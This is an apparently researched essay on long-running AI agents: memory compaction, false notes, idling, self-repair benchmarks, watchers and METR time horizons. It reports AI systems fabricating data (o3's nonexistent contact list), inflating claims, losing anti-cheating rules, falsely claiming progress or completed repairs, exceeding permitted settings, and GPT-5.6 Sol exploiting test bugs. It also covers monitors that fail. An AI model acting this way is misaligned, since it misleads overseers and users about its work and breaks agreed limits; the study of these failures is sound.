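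In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested compaction on realistic jobs that run for hours. They kept the harness fixed, varied when it compacted, and ran each task twice per setting. In one job, the agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The opening message gave three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the original program, could not use the internet, and had to write its own implementation. A separate model then checked which rules each summary still contained. The last two columns below are calculated.

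| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules surviving | Survival at a 1% loss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 99% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 90% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 86% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 74% |

The largest loss comes at the first compaction, and each later one loses roughly 3 to 11% of the remaining rules. The later rows probably exaggerate the trend, because only runs that compact often reach them, and the models in those runs dropped more rules to begin with. The harness had explicitly asked for a summary that kept the user's constraints.

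Task scores hardly changed for the two models with context windows of about a million tokens that compacted often enough to judge. The agents could reread their code from disk after each compaction, which corresponds to a high q in the formula above, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same split appears in real coding sessions. In 44 of them, Salle and colleagues found 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone.

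An instruction the shopkeeper gave the agent once in a chat message, such as never to promise a refund, is the kind most likely to be lost when the conversation is summarised. If the instruction is in a file that the harness loads on every turn, the summariser can't drop it. The agent could still edit the file, a risk the next section covers.

### False notes

Summaries can also add errors. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the AI Village, describes how agents' notes keep a conclusion and drop the doubts that went with it. Within a session, an agent can compare a claim with its log of actions, but after a few summaries only the claim is left. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem: after compaction, an agent cannot tell a plan it wrote from a fact it observed. Most of the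 29 compaction prompts the paper surveyed ask for decisions and next steps, so plans routinely end up among the facts.

Some of the most damaging errors in the AI Village began with made-up information. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts while the agents were organising an event. The list did not exist, but the other agents accepted it and the group lost more than eight hours. When o3 couldn't find real data, it habitually invented plausible placeholders and later treated them as real.

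An error can also grow with each retelling. Kozobarich describes how the charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite, probably automated rejection of a tool they had built to check eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and noted that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million beneficiaries.

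Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, concluded that its computer was broken, and then published a plea for help as a "trapped AI". Tekofsky puts the episode at two weeks in one passage and at "days" in another. During a contest to sell merchandise, the agent logged repeated interface errors in its memory, so it expected the next misclick to be a system fault too. Tekofsky doesn't know whether a fresh copy of the model would have behaved the same way, because the Village runs only one instance of each model.

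Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested the effect of a false note directly. They put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with blocks to stack and hills to climb, and left each one there for 30 hours with its own memory files. They then compared the agents with newcomers whose memory was empty on a set of timed tasks. Experience generally helped. On one task the experienced agents got 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point on average, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But two of the experienced agents built shorter towers than any newcomer did. One agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, its towers got significantly taller.

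A false note like that tends to go uncorrected, since an agent that never places blocks never finds out that placing works. Another island agent had recorded as fact that it couldn't put down a certain rock, and it corrected the note only because it happened to try again from a greater height.

### Breakdowns and idling

Long runs also fail for reasons other than lost notes. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed in some runs, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come. When restocking failed, it declared the business closed, then tried to report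 the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

Other agents stop doing anything useful. Cloos and colleagues found that after a few hours their agents became less active and often fell into idling loops, even though the coding tool they used compacts its context automatically. Starting a new session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, which carried over to the next session. Cloos and colleagues report this as a practical observation and did not measure how much the resets helped. Their agents also had no assigned task, which makes idling more likely than for an agent with a mailbox to answer.

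Agents in the Village that do have goals run into the same trouble. When something blocked Gemini 2.5 Pro, it posted hundreds of nearly identical "I will wait" messages, according to its AI Digest profile, which an AI model wrote. Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised progress and then quit 80 minutes early, and that the Village eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents.

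### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

An agent can work for weeks without making progress while its own notes record steady improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured this in a small pilot. An agent edited a sign-up website over six cycles to try to increase sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, counted how many of a fixed group of simulated users would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The researchers varied only who decided whether to keep each change, and ran each setup three times. The site began at an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

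| Who decides | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups, average | Final sign-ups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 and the next three lowered them to 91, but the agent recorded all six as improvements. The stronger model was more critical, but it accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones.

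Park and Choi then changed the task so that success meant meeting a written list of requirements that anyone could check in the files. The stronger model now made no mistakes, which suggests that it had lacked information, not judgement, in the first task. The agent judging its own work still did badly.

The research began after observations of a real web service whose agent loop ran for about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

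The draft is preliminary and reports three runs per version with one agent model. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on how they weighted the simulator. The direction of the effect is more believable, because a page's text doesn't reveal how visitors will respond to it.

### How well the remedies work

Resets help with idling because they clear the context window, but they don't remove false notes, which the harness reloads into the next session. Gemini 2.5 Pro started a fresh session at every consolidation and still kept its mistaken explanation throughout.

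An append-only log lets an agent add entries but not change earlier ones. Park and Choi recommend one but did not test it separately. The evidence that such records help an agent in its daily work is weak. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This worked no better than ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Kozobarich found that Village agents keep exhaustive records and seldom go back to them. A log is more useful to someone investigating a fault later.

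Checks against something outside the agent's own text have the best support. In the pilot, a simple accept or reject based on the simulator's count worked about as well as giving the agent the numbers, with final averages of 110 and 113 sign-ups respectively. For the shop, an ordinary script could count customer emails that have gone a day without a reply, without relying on the agent's notes. The weakness of these checks is that the measure can be badly chosen. Park and Choi's simulator rewarded the agent for removing the email verification step, which raised sign-ups but would let in fake ones.

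A second agent helps if it checks the evidence itself. In June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro again became convinced of something false, this time that an adversary was blocking its network. The Village's organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), an AI-written summary, GPT-5.4 tested the connection and found that it could load the download page Gemini thought was blocked. Others got Gemini to run a download and a trial software installation. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew the claim. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the turnaround took nine minutes and that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. However, Gemini was no better at its tasks and now blamed bugs for its misclicks.

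In the case of the 93 contacts, the other agents agreed with o3 instead of asking to see the list, and their involvement made the consequences of the error worse. Using a second model to write summaries can also do harm. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write summaries for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score did not measurably fall.

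### Whether newer models have the problem

Tekofsky reports large gains within 2025. GPT-5.2 did not invent resources as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks that had stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are observations of single instances, but they fit the differences that Salle and colleagues measured between models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. Newer models may write better summaries, or models with larger windows may have had more practice at continuing from a summary, and the experiment can't separate the two. Larger windows also help by reducing the number of compactions. When the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, compared with two or fewer at 380,000.

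The problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 idled and recorded false beliefs on the island in 2026. Even a loss of 0.51 rules out of three is 17%, and losing 1% per consolidation is enough to remove most facts within 100 consolidations. Stronger models have come out since these experiments and may do better.

### Why restoring a backup can fail

Restoring a backup, the usual repair for damaged data, works after a disk failure because everyone can see when the damage happened. A false note gives no sign of when the error occurred, because the file still opens normally and matches its fingerprint. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes checking each summary against the history during compaction and deleting entries that the history doesn't support. This check is impossible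 once the harness has discarded the history.

Suppose the shop keeps a copy of the agent's memory from each of the last 14 nights, and the shopkeeper notices that the agent has been quoting the wrong returns policy. If the mistake is 20 days old, every copy contains it. If it is five days old, the older copies don't contain it, but restoring one discards at least five days of accurate notes about orders and customers. The restored agent might then email people it has already answered.

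If the shopkeeper knows which note is wrong, finding the first copy that contains it is easy. With 64 copies, halving the range each time takes six checks. But often there is no single wrong note to look for. The claim about Heifer International became false gradually. Gemini did misclick, and only its explanation was wrong. Later notes may also be based on a false one. Cloos and colleagues had to erase every mention of a belief from two files, and they knew beforehand which belief to look for.

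Editing the current memory is therefore often better than restoring an old copy, but someone first has to suspect that the memory is wrong. An unattended agent has to notice the problem while relying on the same faulty notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have run the download test at any time during the weeks it spent documenting attacks on its computer, but it did so only after other agents pressed it to.

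## How agents diagnose and repair their own software

Broken software is often easier to catch than a false note, because it tends to produce an error message. A lasting repair takes several steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. For example, when the courier renames a field, the shop's agent has to notice that its parcel lookups return blanks, trace them to the new name, edit the lookup tool and test the edit. It then has to install the new version so that it survives a restart, and restore the old one if the edit made things worse.

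### Noticing the fault

In most repair tests, the instructions tell the agent that something needs fixing. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead required agents to notice faults themselves. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The researchers put agents in charge of live demonstration services, such as an online shop, and injected about 60 faults into each over an hour. Every two minutes the harness called the agent, which could see all the alerts so far and its own saved notes. The best method grouped the alerts by fixed rules and called a model only once per check. It matched 77.5% of the faults to an alert they had caused, typically about three minutes after the fault began.

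The researchers had written 44 alert rules beforehand, which an agent in a small shop would lack unless somebody had set them up. *Four Lessons From Three Months Inside An Agentic Harness* (Tunguz, 2026) gives an example of what happens without good alerts. Tunguz, an investor, runs his email through an agent. For six weeks its recorded error rate was zero, although 21 email threads had got stuck, the oldest for 18 days. After he made the system report its failures, the rate rose to 15% and then 34%. He attributes the rise to failures that had previously gone unreported, not to the system getting worse.

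### Finding the cause

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live services, most with a single fault. Each agent had to submit a diagnosis and then repair the service. With models from early 2026, the best diagnosis rate was 72.6% and the best repair rate was 78.5%.

Agents can repair faults they have misdiagnosed, so repairs can outnumber correct diagnoses. They repaired the service 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and model, and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Repairs after a wrong diagnosis succeeded either because a familiar remedy happened to work or because the agent saw the fault persist and tried something else. Some test problems need no diagnosis. Clark and colleagues note that in an older benchmark, a loop that only restarted containers could pass 8 of 18 repair problems.

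The agents usually went wrong by pursuing the first plausible anomaly they found. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those with new kinds of failure, such as hardware errors. When a disk returned intermittent read errors, the agents blamed the application's code, and none of them suggested checking the disk. An agent that reasoned this way might respond to a failing disk by rewriting a working program.

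### Writing the fix

Early systems repaired software poorly unless they could try a fix and see the result. In 2024, Shabani and colleagues found that GPT-4 repaired 37.79% of a set of broken Dockerfiles when given only the build output. Their own system, FlakiDock, repaired 73.55%. It showed the model similar past repairs, ran a build with each proposed fix, and returned any new error for another attempt.

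Current coding agents run such loops routinely. A harder test is repairing a program after a dependency upgrade breaks it. In *DepRepair* (2026), OpenAI's Codex repaired 87.4% of 95 such breaks and Claude Code 81.1%. Success rates were much lower in *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten combinations of model and harness on 203 upgrades. The best combination solved 100 (49.3%), and all ten failed on the same 65.

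The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. Luo and colleagues started from upgrades that an automatic tool had proposed, and kept only those where a person had to change the program as well as the version number. They also withheld the tests used to judge repairs, and most of those tests checked the program's behaviour after the upgrade, not just whether it compiled. Many upgrades are easier than these, so an agent that keeps its packages current would succeed more than 49% of the time. The models were also a few months older than the best now available.

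The failures mostly came from unfinished or misdirected work. Luo and colleagues labelled 1,262 failed attempts, some with several causes:

| Cause | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Incomplete change, with some affected code left as it was | 36.5% |
| Code that runs but behaves wrongly after the upgrade | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 28.6% |

In one task, a new version of a library for the code-hosting service GitLab stored ID numbers in a larger number format. Two agents updated the code that called the library but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old format. An agent would make the same mistake if it fixed the courier's field name in its lookup tool but missed the script that writes the weekly summary.

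More information doesn't always help agents repair software. In *DepRepair*, giving agents the raw list of changes in the new package version lowered Codex's success rate to 73.7% and Claude Code's to 57.9%. Luo and colleagues got better results from a short set of instructions to consult the migration guide, update all the affected code and test the result. With these instructions, the best two combinations solved 15.0% and 6.1% more tasks than before. This may be because a migration guide covers what the package's users must do, while a raw change list mixes this with everything else.

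### Testing the fix and knowing when to stop

Newer models write good fixes quickly but often misjudge whether the job is finished. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 trials on 20 repair tasks with models released up to September 2026. The tasks used working business software, such as an online shop system, under simulated customer traffic. Each agent had an hour and limited permissions. After it finished, hidden checks tested whether the service ran normally for three minutes under continuing traffic, whether the repair held when the service was restarted or the fault was triggered again, and whether the agent had changed only what it was allowed to change.

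The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed about 64% of its trials. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and the other eight models passed between 26% and 44%. Longer reasoning made little difference. Across the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per trial more than doubled. The tasks target known weaknesses of leading models, so success rates on ordinary faults are probably higher. The margins of error are wide because each model attempted each task only three times per setting.

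The agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change. In 55% of the trials they took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. The rest failed in two ways, about equally often.

In some cases, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Often the fault had already caused damage that the agent never cleaned up, such as a backlog of jobs or duplicated records. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it fixed the parcel lookup but forgot the customers who had received blank answers.

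In some trials, the agent kept making changes after the fix and broke a safety rule, for example by raising a connection limit past its permitted maximum. The agent passed 70% of the trials in which it made no further changes after the full fix, and 53% of those in which it did make more. Some of this difference may be due to reverse causation, because an agent that sees signs of trouble has a reason to keep working.

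Faults that occur together are even harder. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, agents carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials, and in 549 of those they declared the repair complete. Only 15 of the 595 trials passed.

Fu and colleagues also cite a benchmark that compared agents with people. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its faults, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

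These results allow a rough estimate of how much repair skill adds to restarts. In the earlier estimate, restarts alone gave an agent a repair coverage of 89.1% and a mean survival of about nine weeks. If the agent also repaired 64% of the tenth of faults that restarting can't clear, coverage would rise to 95.5% and mean survival to about 22 weeks. The true gain would be smaller, because that tenth includes faults that programming skill can't fix, such as expired cards.

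### Applying the repair in time, and undoing it

A correct repair can also come too late. In the continuous test by Tian and colleagues, each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it, with about six active at once. The best method found the exact cause of 49.1% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of them in time. A fixed set of rules that used no language model had the highest repair rate. Some agents made the service worse than if they had done nothing.

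The short deadline partly explains this. Among the few successful repairs, the typical one took between 7 and 13 minutes, longer than many faults lasted. One agent correctly blamed a faulty release, tried two settings changes that didn't help, had a third attempt blocked, and restored the previous release two minutes before the researchers removed the fault. The tests also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run.

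An agent that meets one fault a week can spend an hour on each, so the 2.4% is a poor guide to how it performs on ordinary days. The figure is more relevant when many things break at once, as can happen when an old program is rebuilt. One agent design handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when it faced five, 6.7% when it faced ten and none when it faced about sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not be the only reason for the decline.

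Being able to undo a failed repair can partly make up for poor diagnosis. In *SREGym*, an agent called Stratus diagnosed fewer faults correctly than Claude Code with the same model (61.5% against 72.6%) but repaired slightly more (78.5% against 75.6%). Clark and colleagues credit a feature that undoes a failed repair and tries again. By late August 2026, Tunguz's system had automatically reverted 65 bad releases of its own code, 42 of them because automated tests had failed. It now runs its checks before release. Tunguz writes that a person still has to deal with expired logins and memory limits, and notice when a model describes the work instead of doing it.

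Undoing a repair helps only if the repair would have lasted. In 782 of the 1,948 failed trials that Fu and colleagues examined, a change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger.

### Repairs that break something else

Most of these benchmarks start every task from a clean copy, so they can't show how repairs affect one another over months. The closest evidence on long-term maintenance comes from *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), in which agents changed their own written instructions, but not their code, while working through long series of tasks.

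When an agent's scores stalled or dropped, the harness alerted it and the agent wrote a new rule. A separate program then tested the rule, where possible by replaying up to three failed sessions and up to two successful ones with the rule in force. The program kept the rule only if the failure improved and no measured score fell by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

The program used replays to test 803 rules, accepting 420 (52%) and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not fixed the failure that prompted them, and 211 had fixed it but damaged something that used to work. A check of the original failure alone would have accepted 631 rules (79%), a third of which did damage elsewhere. The 420 accepted rules probably include some harmful ones too, since each test covered at most two healthy sessions.

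Repair coverage should count only repairs that leave the agent in working order. Suppose the agent tests each repair, undoes any that fail the test and tries again until one passes. Let s be the share of attempts that fix the fault cleanly, h the share that fix it but do damage, and m the share of harmful repairs that the test misses. An accepted repair is then either clean or harmful and undetected, so coverage is

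c = s / (s + hm)

The study's figures give s = 420/803 = 0.52 and h = 211/803 = 0.26. The last column again assumes one fault a week and that any damage the test misses stops the agent.

| Harmful repairs that the test misses | Repair coverage | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 3 weeks |
| Half | 80% | 5 weeks |
| One in ten | 95% | 21 weeks |
| One in a hundred | 99.5% | 200 weeks |

When an agent has unlimited attempts at a repair, the quality of its tests matters more than its skill at writing fixes. In the lower rows of the table, doubling the share of clean repairs would roughly double mean survival, while cutting the number of harmful repairs that the tests miss to a tenth would multiply it by nearly ten.

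The calculation overstates the chance of a successful repair by treating attempts as independent, since a model that misreads a fault once will often misread it again. It also overstates the harm from missed damage by treating all of it as fatal. A small drop in a score rarely stops an agent, and damage that later shows up as an ordinary fault may still be repaired. Written rules may also do harm at a different rate than code changes.

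Rules that pass testing individually can still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the self-correcting agent began slightly ahead of an unmodified copy and ended slightly behind it, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules either conflicted or crowded out other information, but they could not tell which. Of the five runs with detailed records, three trended upwards and two downwards. Overall, the self-correcting agents scored higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study didn't compare tested rules with untested ones, so it can't show how much the testing helped.

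### An agent that rewrites itself while running

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a repair to a running agent's code. In the Wactorz system, a language model writes small agents that run continuously, for example to watch a camera. A user asked for an agent that counted people and, on reaching ten, divided the count by zero, which always causes an error. At ten the agent failed three times in four seconds. Wactorz sent the code and the error message to Claude Sonnet 5, which returned a corrected version. The count then continued to 11 and 12 because Wactorz had stored it outside the agent's code. Wactorz also saved the new code, so a restart would not bring back the old version.

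This was one run with a planted fault that produced a clear error message, and Kasnesis and colleagues have not measured how often such repairs succeed. They also point out that the repair removed the division the user had asked for, and write that a repair "restores liveness, not intent". Code that returns a blank when a lookup fails also stops crashing, but it would leave a shopkeeper worse off than a visible crash would.

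Agents can also restore things their operators never asked them to maintain. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, agents rebuilt a shared message store after the response to a server outage erased it, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*.

### When the repairer itself breaks

An agent that repairs its own software can disable itself, unlike one repairing someone else's server. If it edits its harness and the new version won't start, nothing can call the model to diagnose the bad edit. Wactorz avoids this in the simple case because the program that requests repairs is separate from the code under repair. If an agent's code won't compile, Wactorz's monitor reports the failure to the user instead of restarting the agent.

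Even a perfect repairer can't fix the faults that disable it. If one fault in 20 does so, coverage can't exceed 95%, which at one fault a week means a mean survival of 20 weeks. The usual answer is a separate watcher, a small program that the agent can't change. For the shop it could work like this:

1. The watcher keeps a copy of the last version of the harness that worked.
2. The agent writes a new version in a separate folder and asks the watcher to install it.
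3. The watcher starts the new version and gives it a fixed test, such as looking up a parcel whose status is known.
4. If the test fails or no answer arrives within a few minutes, the watcher restarts the old version and saves the error message where the agent can read it.

The agent can then think again with a working harness. If the watcher recovered the agent from nine in ten of the faults that disable the repairer, the limit on coverage would rise from 95% to 99.5%, and the limit on mean survival from 20 weeks to 200. Going back to the old version doesn't help if that version has also stopped working, for example because the provider has retired its model. A watcher on the same machine as the agent also stops when that machine stops.

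Programs that monitor agents can also break. Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a program that reads another agent's logs, diagnoses its problems and proposes changes to its instructions and code. In a staged test, the other agent was telling users their reminders were set before it had confirmation. While VIGIL was diagnosing this, its diagnostic tool crashed because one function passed the same setting to another twice. The rest of VIGIL caught the error, produced a rougher diagnosis from saved data and suggested two ways to correct the tool. Cruz calls this self-repair, but a person made the correction, after which the next run finished normally. VIGIL could diagnose the fault only because the crash was confined to one tool and the program that ran the tools still worked.

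A watcher that uses a model to judge the agent can also be wrong without crashing. While developing their harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the models judging the agent were marking it down for harmless use of the harness's own tools. The judges blamed those tools in about 14% of sampled explanations. After the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions, the share fell to 0.17%.

A second model that checks the first can also fail, so engineers usually end the chain of checks with something too simple to need much repair. For example, the operating system's supervisor can restart the checking model, and a hardware timer can reset the computer if the software stops signalling. Each layer does less than the one above it and changes less often, so it has fewer ways to fail. But these simple layers can only restart the software or restore an old copy of it, so a fault that needs a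 new diagnosis still requires a working model.

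## Is self-maintenance a separate skill from long coding tasks?

Coding agents improve every few months, and several groups measure their progress closely. If self-maintenance is mostly coding, those measurements also roughly indicate how long agents will soon be able to run unattended. If it needs abilities that coding tests don't measure, an agent could code very well and still break down within months.

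### The case for a single skill

Most upkeep consists of small jobs. A programmer could correct the courier's renamed field, pin a package or delete a setting that a new model rejects in minutes, and current agents can complete coding tasks that take people many hours. In the incident tests in the previous section, agents typically made a first correct change within minutes. On this view, an unattended agent faces a long series of easy tasks, and each better coding model is more likely to succeed at every one.

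When a live system fails without any report, a script can supply the kind of description that comes with a coding task. The shop's agent could write a short program that looks up a known parcel every hour and starts a model session if the answer is blank. The model then begins with a clear error message, much as in a coding test. Long quiet periods do no harm, since a timer still works after five months and each session can start fresh. Someone still has to decide what the script should check, but programmers make such decisions whenever they write tests.

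Some test results support this view. In *SaaSBench* (2026), where agents build business software, they usually scored highest on deployment, which covers starting services and setting up the environment they run in. In *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a test of machine-learning engineering in real code repositories, Codex and Claude Code did best on monitoring and on end-to-end tasks. Operations is therefore not an obvious weak spot for coding agents. However, the agents in *MLOps-Bench* received a written task and edited files, so they built monitoring but did not have to watch anything. In *SaaSBench*, agents scored lowest on quality, which includes handling unusual cases, and software that handles these badly will need more repairs later.

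### The case for a separate skill

The opposing view is that writing the fix is the easy part, and that coding tests skip most of the rest.

An agent first has to realise that something is wrong. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing. A script catches only the failures its author thought of. If the agent wrote the script, the script may also contain the agent's misunderstandings. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents failing confidently, consistently and silently. An agent that misreads the courier's date format could write a lookup tool and a test that both contain the error, and the test would pass every hour.

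An agent that maintains itself also has to know when to do nothing, which is the right action at most heartbeats. Nearly every coding task calls for a change, so coding scores don't measure how often an agent would tamper with a healthy system.

Self-maintenance is also riskier because the system is live. Researchers can throw away a test environment after each attempt, but the shop's agent edits the program it is running on while customers wait for answers. Sometimes it should postpone a correct repair until the day's orders have gone out, which a coding test doesn't reward.

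Finally, the agent has to stay alert for months. Fresh sessions prevent the idling described in the section on memory, but an agent that starts from nothing every half hour can't see that the courier's replies have been slowing down for three weeks unless it recorded the reply times.

### What METR's time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how well AI agents do long coding tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

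METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours.

In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, little data remains for estimating the upper limit of its time horizon. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude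 Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Scoring decisions can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests, or used methods the tasks disallowed, more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. The Decoder reports that the resulting estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts. The same behavior would be harmful in upkeep, because an agent that made a health check pass without fixing the service would hide the fault.

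In November 2026, METR published a new version of the measure, with added tasks that would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is only approximate because it comes from a news report about another news report, and the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

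### One long task and fifty short ones

Comparing an agent's time horizon with the length of its run or of a single repair doesn't predict how well it will do unattended. A horizon of 16 or even 40 hours is far shorter than a six-month run, which is about 4,400 hours, but much longer than a ten-minute repair.

METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that waits six months for mail and makes occasional repairs is not doing a 4,400-hour task in that sense, so a 16-hour time horizon doesn't imply that it would fail.

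But small risks add up over many short tasks. Suppose the shop's agent needs 50 repairs in six months, about two a week, and each has a 99% chance of success regardless of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so about two agents in five would fail at least one repair. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal:

| Success rate per repair | Chance of completing all 50 |
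|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A time horizon isn't enough to tell which row applies. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work in a task. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 98.9% of 15-minute repairs (0.5^(1/64)) and have a 58% chance of completing all 50. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours. A METR-style curve through that point and 50% at 16 hours gives lower figures of 98.5% per repair and 46% for all 50. If each repair takes an hour, the chance of completing all 50 is 11% by Ord's method and 5% by the METR-style curve.

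Both calculations extend a curve far beyond the success rates METR reports. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds for upkeep, splitting a half-hour repair into shorter ones would make each one barely more reliable and give the agent more chances to fail.

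An agent that notices a failed repair can try again. If the second attempt were independent of the first, only one repair in 10,000 would fail twice, and the chance of completing all 50 would rise to 99.5%. But repeated attempts tend to have the same outcome. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This tendency helps when a familiar fault returns, because an agent that fixed it once will probably fix it again. If many of the 50 faults are alike, the chance of completing them all is higher than 61%.

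The calculation so far covers only the times when something is broken. At 48 heartbeats a day, the agent checks itself about 8,700 times in six months. If it makes a needless change at one in 1,000 checks when nothing is wrong, that is about nine needless changes. If one in ten of those does damage it can't undo, the chance of lasting six months falls from 61% to about 25%. On these invented but modest numbers, needless repairs are a bigger danger than failed ones, and a coding test would not reveal that danger.

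Repairs can also affect one another, as the accumulating rules in the previous section did. Six months of upkeep then starts to resemble one long task, and it matters whether the risk of failure rises or falls during the work. In METR's data, success falls more slowly with task length than it would if the risk were constant. Ord has since concluded that agents' risk probably declines during a task. Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and agents tend to fail the hard ones early. The remaining tasks are easier, so the overall risk appears to fall even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

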